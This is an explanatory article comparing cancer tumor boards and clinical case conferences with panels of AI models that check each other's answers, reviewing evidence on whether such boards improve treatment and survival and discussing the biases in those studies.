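# Tumor boards and case conferences as a model for checking AI answers with several models

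## What is a tumor board, and how do panels of AI models imitate it?

A tumor board is a regular meeting at which cancer specialists discuss individual patients and recommend treatment. British hospitals call it a multidisciplinary team meeting. Cancer treatment can involve surgery, radiation and many drugs, and no doctor masters all of it. According to *Tumor boards and multidisciplinary cancer treatment* (2026), an overview by thoracic surgeons in São Paulo, the usual core is a surgeon, a medical oncologist (who treats with drugs), a radiation oncologist, an interventional radiologist (who carries out procedures guided by scans) and a pathologist (who examines tissue). Nurses, pharmacists, psychologists and geneticists may join them. Boards specialise by tumor site, so lung cancer and breast cancer patients are discussed by different boards.

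AI developers now give difficult questions to several language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, and have the models review one another's answers. Such a group, whether of different models or copies of one model, is called a panel. Many panels openly copy the tumor board, with models assigned the roles of oncologist, radiologist and chair. Whether this makes sense depends on what a tumor board does. One patient's case illustrates most of that.

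### One patient's route through a board

A case begins with a referral from the treating doctor. In England, NHS England's *Streamlining Multi-Disciplinary Team Meetings* (2020) makes that doctor responsible for the accuracy of what the board receives. Before the meeting, a coordinator and the chair gather the file. NHS England lists what it must contain before a board may settle a case by standard protocol, without discussion: the date of diagnosis, the stage of the cancer, the tissue diagnosis, the patient's general fitness and other illnesses, any relevant genetic tests, possible clinical trials, and the patient's own preference, if known. A case that goes to full discussion needs those facts at least as much, but they are often missing. In the Royal College of Radiologists' *Evaluating cancer multidisciplinary team (MDT) meetings* (2026), 44% of the 1,455 British staff surveyed named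 referral forms with too little detail as a problem, and 40% named pathology results that had not arrived.

At a tumor board meeting, someone presents the patient's history, the radiologist goes through the scans, the pathologist describes the tissue, and the others comment until the chair can state a recommendation. Real transcripts of these discussions are rare. *OpenTumorBoard* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) collects 611 cases from recordings of 219 meetings on YouTube. In one case, a man had prostate cancer, and somebody proposed early in the discussion to irradiate his prostate bed again, which is the tissue left after a surgeon removes the prostate. The radiation oncologist pointed out that he had already received 71.8 gray (Gy), the unit of absorbed radiation. That is about a full course, and nearby healthy tissue can tolerate only a limited amount. The board then dropped the proposal.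 PSA is a blood protein that tends to rise when prostate cancer grows, and after 32 turns of conversation the board settled on surveillance, with the next step to depend on how fast the patient's PSA doubled.

This example supports the use of tumor boards, and Li and colleagues offer it to show the value of back-and-forth discussion, but it has two possible explanations. If the dose was in the slides that everybody saw, one careful reader could have caught it, and a board helps because more people check the file. If the dose came from the radiation oncologist's own records or memory, the others could not have found it however carefully they read, and a board helps because its members know different things. A panel of models can imitate the first kind of help fairly easily. The second is harder, since models that all receive the same case summary have no private records to add.

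The case also got more time than most. Discussions in the collection have a median length of 17 minutes, with 7 slides and 28 specialist turns, though Li and colleagues acknowledge that publicly posted meetings may not be representative. British boards work much faster. In the Royal College of Radiologists' survey, the typical meeting had 11 to 20 people, lasted one to two hours and covered 21 to 40 patients. Breast boards typically covered 61 to 80 patients in two to three hours, which leaves less than three minutes per patient. NHS England cites a 2017 Cancer Research UK study in which about half of patients got two minutes or less.

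After the discussion, England's national cancer dataset records every meeting and the care plan. The board makes a recommendation, but NHS England leaves the treatment decision to the responsible clinician and the patient. The patient has usually not attended the meeting. One respondent told the Royal College of Radiologists that "MDTs miss one major component: the patient". So the man with the rising PSA still has to hear the plan from his own doctor, who may know things about him that the board did not, and he can turn it down.

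This sequence does not establish that surveillance was the right choice. Li and colleagues score AI models against the recorded conclusions, so the scores measure how closely a model agrees with a board and do not take into account how the patients fared.

### Conferences that diagnose

A tumor board is one kind of case conference, a scheduled meeting at which several clinicians discuss a patient to decide on diagnosis or care. Some case conferences are held mainly to reach a diagnosis. The best-known example is for interstitial lung disease, a group of conditions that inflame or scar the lungs, because a scan, a biopsy and a blood test may each suggest a different diagnosis. *The characterisation of interstitial lung disease multidisciplinary team meetings* (Richeldi, Launders and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 457 centres in 64 countries and found that 350 held formal meetings. Nearly all of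 these meetings covered diagnosis, and most also covered management. Only 5.5% of the centres with meetings routinely discussed every new case, so someone usually decides beforehand which patients get a conference.

Richeldi and colleagues note that specialists have proposed the meeting's diagnosis as the gold standard for these diseases. But if the group's diagnosis defines the correct answer, nobody can use that standard to count the group's mistakes. Counting them requires outside evidence, such as how the disease later develops.

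### How models check each other

The same difficulty explains why people want panels of models. Nobody needs a panel when there is a quick and reliable check. For example, a programmer can run the tests, and a mathematician can put a formal proof through a proof checker. Many high-stakes answers can't be checked this way when the decision has to be made. A doctor choosing between radiation and surveillance will later see the result of the chosen option, but never the result of the other. Someone who asks a model to interpret a contract or plan a treatment is in much the same position. The remaining option is to ask for more opinions and treat agreement as a sign of correctness, but agreement is evidence only to the extent that the reviewers would not all make the same mistake.

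There are several ways to collect those opinions, and a small question is enough to tell them apart. May a patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin also take ibuprofen for a sore knee? (The usual advice is no, because the combination raises the risk of bleeding.)

Voting is the simplest method. Five models answer without access to each other's replies, and the most common answer wins. If three answer no and two answer yes, the panel's answer is no.

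Self-consistency is voting with a single model. A language model picks its words partly at random, so its reasoning will differ somewhat across five runs on the warfarin question, and each run's answer counts as one vote. This reduces occasional mistakes but does little about a mistake the model makes nearly every time.

In a debate, the models read each other's answers and reasons and revise their own over one or more rounds. One of the two models that answered yes may change its answer after reading the argument about bleeding. But a model that answered no may just as easily read a confident claim that low doses are harmless and wrongly switch to yes.

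Judged debate works more like a courtroom. One model must argue that ibuprofen is fine and another that it is dangerous, regardless of what each would have answered alone. A separate judge, human or model, then decides between them. The debate is meant to help a judge who could not have answered the question unaided recognise a bad argument once an opponent points out the flaw.

A role-based panel is the closest copy of the tumor board. The developer instructs one model to act as a pharmacist, another as a cardiologist and a third as a family doctor. Each comments on the warfarin question from its assigned specialty, and a chair combines the comments into one answer. The members can all run on the same model. *Enhancing diagnostic capability with multi-agents conversational large language models* (2025) tested panels on 302 rare-disease cases, and the best version had four "doctor" agents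 and a supervisor, all built on OpenAI's GPT-4. (An agent here is a model with a task and some freedom in how to carry it out.) This panel named the disease more accurately than either GPT-4 alone or self-consistency, but it also generated more text. A fair test of the discussion itself would allow every method the same number of model calls or the same amount of text.

Developers vary widely in which parts of the tumor board they copy. *Multi-Agent Medical Decision Consensus Matrix System* (2025) starts from the premise that team meetings are the gold standard in cancer care, and it uses seven agents. Only two represent doctors, an oncologist and a radiologist. The other five are a nurse, a patient advocate, a nutritionist, a psychologist and a rehabilitation therapist. The panel has no surgeon, pathologist or radiation oncologist, but the patient advocate is a good addition because patients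 seldom attend real tumor boards. The system measures the agents' agreement with Kendall's coefficient of concordance, which runs from 0 (no agreement in how the members rank the options) to 1 (identical rankings). The paper reports an average of 0.823.

*TumorBoard* (2026), a system for brain cancer, treats agreement more cautiously and warns that fluent consensus can hide circular agreement. Each role has its own duties for gathering information, which is closer to what happened in the prostate case than job titles alone. A "safety governor" applies rules about risks and prerequisites before the chair writes anything, and the system computes consensus on individual claims, which are linked to their sources. *TumorBoard* also credits the panel with an improvement over a single model only if the improvement remains when both use the same underlying model, reference material and context, and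 generate the same amount of text.

At the other extreme, Li and colleagues simulate the board by instructing one model to write the whole transcript, including the moderator's and specialists' parts, and then the conclusion. The "radiation oncologist's" and "surgeon's" contributions are therefore based on the same material. The best of the 14 models they tried scored only 2.78 out of 5 for agreement with the real board.

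### Panels in use in 2026

Multi-model review is now an ordinary product feature, though the products resemble a tumor board less than the research systems do. In March 2026 Microsoft added two versions to Researcher, the tool in its Copilot assistant that writes long reports from web and workplace sources. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026) describes the first, Critique, in which one model plans, searches and drafts, and a second reviews the draft for the reliability of its sources, its completeness and its evidence, then produces an improved report. Critique is the default when the user leaves the choice of model on automatic. On a benchmark of 100 research tasks graded by another model, it scored higher than the single-model version by 3.33 points for breadth and depth, 3.04 for presentation and 2.58 for factual accuracy. The announcement does not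 report how much extra text Critique generates, so readers cannot tell how much of the gain came from review and how much from additional work.

The second version, Council, has a model from OpenAI and one from Anthropic write complete reports separately. A judge model then summarises where the reports agree, where they differ and what each adds. The models don't debate or vote, and the user keeps both reports. As of August 2026, Microsoft still restricted Council to customers in its early-access program.

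xAI, the developer of the Grok models, hides much more. Under the beta feature described in xAI's *Multi Agent*, 4 or 16 agents discuss a query and a leader agent writes the answer. By default the user receives only the leader's answer and its tool calls, such as web searches, while the other agents' reasoning stays out of view. A user therefore cannot see whether one of the sixteen objected. Not every product with several agents is a panel, either. OpenAI offers a multi-agent beta for GPT-6.2 Astra and other models in which a root agent splits a job among subagents that work in parallel. That is delegation, and it need not involve anyone checking the same answer twice.

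The medical systems are at an earlier stage. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) describes Microsoft's MAI-DxO, which turns one language model into a "virtual panel of physicians" that asks questions, orders tests and proposes a diagnosis. With OpenAI's o3 model, it solved 85.5% of 304 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with an average of 20% for 21 practising physicians. The researchers did not let those physicians consult colleagues or textbooks, so the study did not compare the simulated panel with a real case conference. King and Nori call the system a research demonstration that is not approved for clinical use.

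Oxford's TrustedMDT is more modest and keeps the human board. The University of Oxford's *An AI Copilot for Cancer Care, from Oxford University* describes three agents, which summarise the patient's record, determine the stage of the cancer and draft a treatment plan from clinical guidelines. Specialists then review the output at their own meeting. Microsoft's *Agentic AI in action* said an evaluation and pilot would start at Oxford University Hospitals in the first quarter of 2026. The hospital's study listing, *Evaluation and simulated pilot deployment of "TrustedMDT-Copilot"*, describes the pilot as simulated. The system's appeal is that it could reduce preparation time. Microsoft cites a finding that clinicians spend 1.5 to 2.5 hours per patient going through scans, slides, notes and genetic data. This kind of system does the work of the coordinator and the referring doctor, and the specialists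 at the meeting might catch its mistakes.

### What the borrowing assumes

The case for replacing a tumor board with a panel of AI models rests on three claims. The first is that tumor boards improve decisions. This is less obvious than their standing in hospitals suggests, since a board can change a treatment plan without making it better. The second is that the improvement comes from discussion. A board also requires somebody to collect the scans, get the pathology results and write down a plan, and if most of the benefit comes from that work, developers who copy the discussion are copying the wrong part. The third is that a model given a clinical role behaves like the clinician. Telling a model to act as a radiation oncologist will change what it writes about radiation, but it will not supply an earlier dose that is missing from the file.

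## Do tumor boards improve treatment and survival?

Tumor boards often change treatment plans, and cancer patients whose cases go to a board live longer on average than patients whose cases don't. Showing that the board causes the longer survival is much harder, because nearly all the evidence comes from ordinary hospital records, in which doctors chose whom to refer, rather than from randomised trials.

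Changed plans, better care and longer life are separate outcomes. In these studies, better care usually means that more patients get the tests and treatments that guidelines recommend, which may or may not help them live longer.

### Changed plans

Researchers usually measure changes to management decisions by recording the treating doctor's plan before the meeting and comparing it with the board's recommendation. *The impact of tumor board on cancer care* (Specchia, Frisicale and colleagues, 2020) summarises five systematic reviews of boards. One, by Lamb and colleagues (2011), found that boards changed between 2 and 52% of management decisions. *The Effects of Multidisciplinary Team Meetings on Clinical Practice* (Kočo, Weekenstroo and colleagues, 2021) looked at 14 such studies in colorectal, lung, prostate and breast cancer and found a similar range, 1.6 to 58%.

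This range is too wide to be a useful estimate, partly because the rate of change differs by cancer type. Boards changed more than half of lung cancer plans but only about 16% of colorectal ones. Kočo and colleagues suggest that lung cancer guidelines are less comprehensive and change more often, which leaves more to discuss. The rate also depends on how settled the plan was beforehand. In one colorectal study, the board changed 45.5% of the plans that doctors had called tentative and 9.6% of those they had called definitive. So some of the changes reported in this literature are boards finishing plans that doctors had left open.

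Even a real reversal may not be an improvement. Suppose there are two possible treatments, and the doctor picks the better one for 80 of 100 patients. The board also picks the better one for 80, but its mistakes are independent of the doctor's. The board will correct 16 of the doctor's 20 mistakes and replace 16 good plans with bad ones. A study that counts changes would report that the board altered 32% of plans, well inside the published range, although the patients as a group gained nothing. To detect this, researchers would need to know which plan was better for each patient, which a count of changes doesn't show.

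The counts are also unreliable. Kočo and colleagues point out that the doctor who wrote the initial plan often attended the meeting and could argue for it. The other members might know the plan even when that doctor was absent. In some studies, the same doctor also judged afterwards whether the plan had changed. Knowing the doctor's plan probably makes a board more likely to keep it, so these studies may miss some disagreement. A few studies avoided this by hiding the initial plan from the board or asking an independent physician to write it.

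### Better care

Boards do seem to make the examination of patients more thorough. In Kočo's review, all three colorectal studies that counted MRI scans found more of them with a board, and four of the five that counted CT scans found more of those. More scans should make staging (judging how far the cancer has spread) more accurate, but the counts don't show whether the stage was right. The reviews that Specchia and colleagues summarise also found more complete staging and closer adherence to guidelines. One of them, on gastrointestinal cancers, reports that boards reached an accurate diagnosis in 89 to 93.5% of the cases evaluated. Diagnostic accuracy is a more useful measure than a count of changes, but the figure would be more informative if it were compared with the accuracy of individual doctors on the same patients.

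The effects on treatment are less consistent. In colorectal cancer, one study found that chemotherapy use rose after a hospital introduced its board, and another found that it fell. Two studies found that colorectal patients waited longer for surgery when a board discussed their cases. In lung cancer, one study found a shorter wait for treatment and another a longer one. One British study put the annual cost of a single hospital's colorectal meetings at £162,734.

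Keating, Landrum and Lamont (2012) compared hospitals instead of individual patients. They asked 138 US veterans' hospitals whether they had a tumor board, and linked the answers to records of patients diagnosed with colorectal, lung, prostate, blood or breast cancer between 2001 and 2004. Three quarters of the hospitals had at least one board. Having a board was associated with a difference on only seven of 27 measures of recommended care, use of services and survival, and several of those differences went in an unexpected direction. For example, guidelines recommend that lymphoma patients on a common chemotherapy also receive drugs that raise the white blood cell count. Hospitals with a specialised blood cancer board gave these drugs to 39.4% of such patients, compared with 61.3% at hospitals with a general board and 56.4% at hospitals with none.

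Seven out of 27 also overstates the result. With the usual threshold of p < 0.05, a useless intervention will pass one test in twenty by luck, so 27 tests should produce one or two false positives. The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which here lowers it to about 0.0019. Only one of the 27 associations met the stricter threshold. The correction can hide small real effects, but its strictness doesn't explain why some associations were in the wrong direction.

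Comparing hospitals has the advantage that the results don't depend on which patients doctors decide to refer. But it counts every patient at a hospital with a board as a board patient, including those the board never discussed, which dilutes any benefit to the patients it did discuss. The survey also asked whether boards existed, which is a poor guide to how well they worked. Keating and colleagues say that boards may have no effect, or that their effect may depend on their structure and their members' expertise. The study is good evidence that merely having a board doesn't guarantee better care, but much weaker evidence about the effect of a well-run board.

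### Longer life

Survival studies usually report a hazard ratio. The hazard is the death rate at a given moment among patients who are still alive, and the hazard ratio here is the hazard for patients with a tumor board divided by the hazard for patients without one. If 7 of every 100 surviving patients with a board die in a certain month, and 10 of every 100 without one do, the hazard ratio for that month is about 0.7. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio below 1 favours the board.

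The standard method, Cox regression, assumes that the hazard ratio stays constant over time and adjusts it for recorded differences between patients, such as age and stage. If the assumption holds and a fraction S of the comparison group is alive at some date, the fraction alive in the board group is S raised to the power of the hazard ratio. For example, if half of the comparison group is alive after a year, a hazard ratio of 0.72 implies that 0.5^0.72, or about 61%, of the board group is alive. Deaths within the year fall from 50 to 39 per 100 patients, a drop of 22%, not 28%. The percentage drop in total deaths shrinks further over time because everyone eventually dies.

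Two reviews link tumor boards to longer survival. *The impact of multidisciplinary cancer conferences on overall survival* pools 59 studies with 134,287 patients and reports a hazard ratio of 0.67. Median survival was 30.2 months for patients with a board and 19.0 months for those without. *Management changes and survival outcomes for cancer patients after multidisciplinary team discussion* (*Cancer Treatment Reviews*, 2025) found 179 comparative studies. Of these, 37 studies with 56,187 patients reported hazard ratios adjusted for other patient characteristics. All 37 favoured boards, with hazard ratios from 0.1 to 0.96.

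A hazard ratio of 0.96 is a 4% reduction in the death rate, while 0.1 is a 90% reduction, which would make tumor boards one of the most effective interventions in oncology. It's hard to believe that both numbers measure the same effect. I², which estimates how much of the variation between studies goes beyond chance, was 87%. The studies might differ in their boards, their patients or how biased they are. Results were more consistent for breast cancer (hazard ratio 0.86) and the most common type of liver cancer (0.82), and both showed a smaller benefit than the overall 0.67.

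The agreement of all 37 studies is strong evidence only if they could easily have erred in different directions. If they share a bias that favours boards, they will agree whether or not boards work, and pooling them will make the estimate more precise without removing the bias. There are good reasons to suspect a shared bias. Kočo and colleagues reviewed 41 studies, which covered plans and care as well as survival, and judged the risk of bias critical in 22 and serious in 17. The other two reported too little to judge.

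### Which patients get discussed

The most obvious problem is selection, because doctors may refer patients who would have lived longer anyway. *Multidisciplinary team meetings improve survival in patients with esophageal cancer* (Lindblad, Jestin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this problem with Swedish national registry data on 6,837 patients diagnosed between 2006 and early 2018. Boards had discussed 5,276 of them and had not discussed 1,338, and the information was missing for the rest. Median survival was 10.7 months for patients whom a board had discussed and 4.5 months for those it had not. After adjustment, the hazard ratio was 0.72 (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.78).

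The two groups were quite different to begin with:

| | Discussed by a board | Not discussed |
|---|---|---|
| Median age | 69 | 76 |
| Known distant metastases | 30.9% | 38.6% |
| Overall stage missing from the record | 11.7% | 34.5% |
| More than 12 years of education | 18.3% | 11.7% |
| Diagnosed in 2014 or later | 41.7% | 13.9% |

Younger patients with less metastatic disease would be expected to live longer even if the board had no effect. Lindblad and colleagues adjusted for everything in this table, and also for sex, other illnesses, marital status, tumor type and whether the planned treatment was meant to cure. This removes part of the problem, but no statistical model can fully adjust for missing stages, and a third of the undiscussed patients had no stage recorded. Some of them may have been too ill for the necessary scans. Others may have missed the scans because no board asked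 for them, in which case getting them staged is one of the improvements a board would have made.

The Swedish researchers also point out that two patients can look identical in the registry when one is clearly fitter, and they think the fitter one is more likely to reach the board. A surgeon may refer an 83-year-old who walks briskly into the clinic, but not one with the same recorded stage who arrives in a wheelchair. The study found that boards helped the oldest patients most, with a hazard ratio of 0.59 among those aged 80 or over. Perhaps boards correct doctors who give up on old patients too early, but the result could also arise because doctors are choosiest when they refer the very old.

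There is some support for the first explanation. Among patients with no prospect of a cure, boards planned active treatment to control the disease or its symptoms for 69.5%, compared with 30.0% for doctors without a board. Doctors also planned to attempt a cure for 46.7% of the patients discussed by a board and 17.3% of the others. If the board caused some of that difference, adjusting for the aim of treatment removes part of its real benefit. But if the difference only reflects who was fit enough for surgery, an unadjusted estimate would attribute to the board a benefit that came from the patients' better health. We can't tell from the registry which is true, so 0.72 could be wrong in either direction. Apart from the question of adjustment, unrecorded differences in fitness probably make it too favourable.

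### Surviving until the meeting

The other major problem is immortal time bias. A patient has to be alive on the day of the meeting for the board to discuss the case. If researchers count survival from diagnosis, everyone in the board group is guaranteed to survive the wait for the meeting, while patients who die during it are counted in the comparison group.

Suppose doctors diagnose cancer in 100 patients, and 10 die before the tumor board meets. The board discusses 60 of the remaining 90. Discussion has no effect on survival, and half of the patients in each group die within the year. That makes 30 deaths among the 60 discussed patients, or 50%. The undiscussed group has 15 deaths among the 30 who lived until the meeting, plus the 10 early deaths, so 25 of 40 patients died, or 62.5%. The board appears to save lives only because the undiscussed group includes the patients who died before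 the meeting.

Engelhardt, Ihorst and colleagues (2021), in *Multidisciplinary tumor boards and their analyses*, found this mistake in a published study from the University of Bonn. The Bonn researchers had matched 227 patients whose cases went to a board with 227 whose cases did not. They found longer survival only among patients whom boards had discussed at least three times, and concluded that more meetings per case improved outcomes. Engelhardt and colleagues reply that a patient has to live long enough to be discussed three times. The same patients did not respond better to treatment or go longer before their cancer progressed, which also makes a real benefit less likely. Engelhardt's group itself works with tumor boards and values them.

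Researchers have two standard remedies. A landmark analysis measures survival from a fixed date after diagnosis and leaves out everyone who died before that date. A time-dependent covariate counts each patient as undiscussed until the day of the meeting and as discussed from then on. In the example above, measuring survival from the day of the meeting gives the correct result, 50% deaths in each group.

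Lindblad and colleagues tried the first remedy. They started follow-up 21 days after diagnosis and found no significant difference from their main result. This is reassuring, but the remedy is incomplete because 21 days was the median time from diagnosis to the meeting. About half of the discussed patients had their meeting later, so they were still guaranteed to survive for some time after follow-up began. In the example, suppose that 6 of the 10 early deaths happen before day 21 and 4 happen between day 21 and the meeting. The undiscussed group then has 19 deaths among 34 patients, or 56%, against 50% for the discussed group, so about half of the false benefit remains.

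In Sweden the remaining bias from guaranteed survival is probably small, since a few weeks could hardly account for most of a six-month gap in median survival. A time-dependent analysis would settle that part of the question, but it would not correct for selection. A frail patient whom the surgeon never refers is still in the comparison group on day 21 and is likely to die soon afterwards.

### What changed in Glasgow

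In *Effects of multidisciplinary team working on breast cancer survival*, Kesson, Allardice and colleagues (2012) avoid both problems by comparing whole areas in the west of Scotland. In October 1995, the health authority for Greater Glasgow introduced team care for all its breast cancer patients, while the neighbouring areas carried on as before. The researchers followed 13,722 women diagnosed between 1990 and 2000, and classified each woman by where she was diagnosed, whether or not a team ever discussed her. So a doctor's choice of whom to refer could not affect the comparison, and women who died before a team could discuss them were still counted.

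Breast cancer mortality was 11% higher in Glasgow than in the surrounding areas before the reform (hazard ratio 1.11) and 18% lower afterwards (0.82). Five-year breast cancer survival rose from 71.3% to 79.2% in Glasgow and from 73.6% to 75.9% elsewhere. The improvement elsewhere is a rough estimate of how much survival would have improved in Glasgow without the reform, so Glasgow's extra gain was 5.6 percentage points (7.9 minus 2.3). Deaths from all causes followed the same pattern, with hazard ratios of 1.06 before and 0.89 after. This is much better evidence than the usual comparison of discussed and undiscussed patients, and it makes it quite plausible that the reform itself helped patients.

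But the weekly case discussion was only one part of the reform. Glasgow set up five teams, each led by a specialist surgeon who performed more than 50 breast cancer operations a year. Doctors outside the five main centres who operated on few patients could no longer treat breast cancer. The teams followed guidelines written by the surgeon whose patients had survived longest before the reform. They audited their own work, and their leaders met regularly with the director of public health to review the results and reduce departures from the guidelines.

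The hospital figures suggest that the other changes in the reform mattered. Among Glasgow hospitals with enough patients to compare, eight treated breast cancer before the reform and five did afterwards. Five-year survival ranged from 36.7 to 76.8% at the original eight and from 78.5 to 80.2% at the later five. Moving patients away from the hospital with the lowest survival would raise the average even without team meetings. Centralisation can't explain all of the improvement, though, because the lowest survival among the later five hospitals was above the highest among the original eight.

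Kesson and colleagues think it unlikely that specialist surgeons alone explain the gain, since some Glasgow women already had specialist surgeons before 1995. But they note that the effect is about as large as the difference earlier research found between specialist and non-specialist surgeons. The benefit was concentrated in older women. The reform made no visible difference among women under 50, while the hazard ratio among those aged 80 or over went from 1.24 to 0.75. Kesson and colleagues suggest that the guidelines, which set no age limits, gave doctors more confidence to treat older women actively. If so, a good part of the benefit may have come from the guidelines.

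### Randomised trials of molecular tumor boards

A randomised trial would solve most of these problems, because it would assign patients at random to have a board or not. Such a trial is now very difficult for ordinary tumor boards, because many countries treat the meeting as a standard part of care and doctors may consider withholding it unethical. By 2018, boards in Sweden discussed more than 95% of esophageal cancer patients, which leaves very few for a comparison group.

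Randomised trials do exist for a newer variant, the molecular tumor board. Its members interpret genetic tests of a tumor and recommend drugs aimed at the particular mutations they find. Russo, Giacobini and colleagues (2026), in *Molecular Tumor Boards clinical impact on patient care and structural features*, reviewed 78 studies of these boards, seven of them randomised. They kept the different study designs separate, which makes it possible to see how much the answer depends on the method:

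| Study design | Studies with survival data | Hazard ratio for death | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trials | 5 | 0.87 | 0.76 to 1.01 |
| Non-randomised clinical trials | 5 | 0.83 | 0.65 to 1.05 |
| Prospective observational studies | 9 | 0.56 | 0.36 to 0.86 |
| Retrospective observational studies | 12 | 0.62 | 0.56 to 0.69 |

The retrospective studies suggest a 38% lower death rate, and the randomised trials suggest a 13% lower rate, with an interval that just includes no effect. Study design explained 79% of the variation between the survival results. As Russo and colleagues point out, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of molecular tumor board data on clinical effectiveness* (Gladstone, Beha and colleagues, 2025), an earlier meta-analysis with no randomised trials, reported an even larger apparent benefit, with a hazard ratio of 0.46.

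The two biases described above largely explain the gap. Of the 12,176 patients in Gladstone's review, only 20.8% received the treatment that the board recommended. When a study compares these patients with the rest, everyone in the treated group was well enough to start a new drug, but some people in the other group were not. Russo and colleagues found that in nearly half of the studies the comparison group was vaguely described and often included patients who had deteriorated too far for treatment or had died.

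The randomised trials found a clearer effect on cancer progression, with a hazard ratio for progression or death of 0.73 (interval 0.64 to 0.84). The absolute gains were small. In the four trials that reported median time to progression, it was 2.3 months with the board against 2.0 without, 5.5 against 2.9, 6.0 against 4.4, and 3.5 against 2.8. Median overall survival was longer with the board in two of these trials and shorter in the other two.

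Even these trials don't isolate the board's effect. The board patients received drugs matched to their mutations, while the comparison patients mostly received standard care, chemotherapy or their own physician's choice of treatment. Patients who improved on a matched drug might have improved just as much if one well-informed oncologist had read the genetic report and prescribed it. Byrne and Kolesar (2026) make this point in *Precision oncology's translation gap*, a commentary on the review, though they favour wider use of the boards. A trial of the board itself would give doctors in both groups the same test results and access to the same drugs, and randomise only whether a board discusses the patient's case.

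We can't tell from this how much the effect for ordinary tumor boards, pooled at 0.67, would shrink in randomised trials, because molecular boards deal with different decisions, often for patients who have run out of standard options. But almost all studies of ordinary boards are of the kinds that gave the most favourable results for molecular boards, so it seems reasonable to expect a smaller effect than the pooled figure suggests.

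### Randomised trials of case conferences

Outside oncology, researchers have run randomised trials of case conferences. One line of this work began with a pilot study, without a control group, of people living at home with advanced heart or lung disease. The pilot, *Case conferences between general practitioners and specialist teams*, covered 23 conferences and found significant reductions in emergency visits, hospital admissions and time in hospital afterwards. Before-and-after figures like these can mislead because patients tend to enter such studies after a bad spell, and their next few months will often be calmer even without a conference.

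Mallon, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating palliative care case conferences in primary care*, tested a similar idea in a randomised controlled trial of family practices in northern Germany. For the analysis, 49 practices remained, with 172 patients who had advanced heart failure, chronic lung disease or dementia. In the conference group, a palliative care nurse spoke with the patient, then discussed the case by telephone with a palliative care physician and the family doctor for about half an hour. Over 48 weeks, patients in the conference group had 21% fewer hospital admissions than those in the control group, but the 95% interval ran from 51% fewer to 26% more. Quality of life and self-rated health did not improve either.

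This trial can't rule out a moderate benefit. The researchers had planned it to detect a 40% reduction in admissions, and the pandemic made recruitment harder and moved most of the nurses' visits to the telephone. A simpler explanation for the weak result is that the conferences may have changed patients' care very little, since a recommendation can help only if someone carries it out. Of the 70 conference patients with follow-up information, 37% never discussed the results with their family doctor. Only two patients in the conference group went on to specialist palliative care at home, the same number as in the control group.

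A trial in Ontario tested case conferences that gave each patient far more time than most tumor boards can. Stewart, Fortin and colleagues (2021), in *Patient-centred innovation for multimorbidity care*, randomised 163 people with at least three chronic conditions to a conference group or a control group. A nurse spent about an hour with each patient in the conference group to find out what mattered to them, and then assembled around six professionals, such as a family doctor, a psychiatrist, a pharmacist and a social worker. They met with the patient for 60 to 90 minutes and agreed on a plan, which the nurse helped the patient follow for four months. Yet the conference group did no better than the control group on managing their illnesses or on confidence in doing so. On the ten-point confidence scale, the conference patients ended at 5.9 and the controls at 6.1.

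Richer patients in the conference group did show better mental health, but the researchers looked at that subgroup only after the fact. Outcomes were worse when more professionals attended the conference. Large groups may overwhelm patients with advice, or the nurse may have invited more people when the patient was sicker. The trial also did not cleanly compare conferences with care by a lone doctor, because about three quarters of the patients came from practices with a nurse practitioner and a social worker on site. In interviews, patients in the conference group said they valued the team and felt supported, so satisfaction with a conference is a poor substitute for measuring its effects.

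Specialists can agree on a treatment without improving the patient's outcome. *Case conferences for infective endocarditis* describes a hospital that introduced conferences for patients with this dangerous heart infection. The specialists agreed on a recommendation for every patient, but a before-and-after comparison found no change in complications or deaths. The study was small and not randomised, so it could easily have missed a benefit.

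## Does discussion add anything to the members' separate opinions?

A tumor board might help because it gathers several experts or because the experts talk to each other. Outcome studies can't separate these effects, since they compare patients who had a board with patients who had none. To separate them, researchers must record what each member thought before the meeting, or compare people who talk with the same number of people who don't. The result affects whether a system for checking AI answers should copy the discussion or only the separate opinions. Separate opinions are easier to collect from people than a discussion is to arrange, and separate answers from language models require less text than a debate.

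### A lung cancer team before and after discussion

*Decision Making in a Multidisciplinary Cancer Team* (Kee, Owen and Leathem, 2004) followed a lung cancer team's decisions on 50 newly diagnosed patients. The clinicians completed questionnaires before and after each discussion about the treatment they recommended and the outcomes they predicted.

The researchers judged each recommendation by its "net utility loss". A utility is a number for how good an outcome is, for example from 0 for death to 1 for full health. The expected utility of a treatment is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely they are. The net utility loss is the expected utility of the best treatment according to the doctor's own predictions, minus the expected utility of the treatment the doctor recommended.

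Suppose a doctor thinks surgery gives a patient a 50% chance of an outcome with utility 0.9 and a 50% chance of one with utility 0.1, so its expected utility is 0.5. The doctor puts the expected utility of radiotherapy at 0.4. Recommending surgery then has a loss of 0, and recommending radiotherapy has a loss of 0.1 because it falls 0.1 short of surgery. A discussion that persuades the doctor to switch from radiotherapy to surgery therefore counts as improving the decision.

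On average, discussion produced no change in net utility loss that the researchers could distinguish from zero. They warn that the study had modest statistical power and could have missed a real benefit. Some discussions may also have helped while others did harm, leaving an average near zero.

A more basic limitation is that the measure takes the doctor's predictions as given. Suppose the doctor in the example recommends surgery, but the radiologist points out that the cancer has spread. The doctor lowers the estimate for surgery to 0.2 and recommends radiotherapy instead. The loss is 0 both before and after the discussion, although the radiologist has spared the patient a useless operation. So the study tests whether discussion makes doctors' recommendations fit their predictions better, and it could miss improvements in the predictions themselves.

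Clinicians' predictions leave plenty of room for such improvements. *A Systematic Review of Predictions of Survival in Palliative Care* covers 42 papers on how well clinicians predict the survival of dying patients. When clinicians chose from a fixed list of outcomes, their accuracy ranged from 23 to 78% across studies. A rough pooling of estimates given in days suggests that clinicians predicted a median survival of 44 days when the actual median was 25, though the reviewers advise caution because the studies differ so much. If lung cancer specialists make errors of this size, a poor recommendation can still have a net utility loss of zero.

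The second result from Kee and colleagues does not depend on utilities. In 87 instances, a specialist's initial preference differed from the group's final choice. The specialist agreed with the group after the discussion in only 23 of these (26%). If the specialists had disagreed mainly because some lacked facts that others had, hearing those facts should have led more of them to agree. Kee and colleagues conclude that their study does not support the idea that discussion improves decisions by closing a gap in knowledge.

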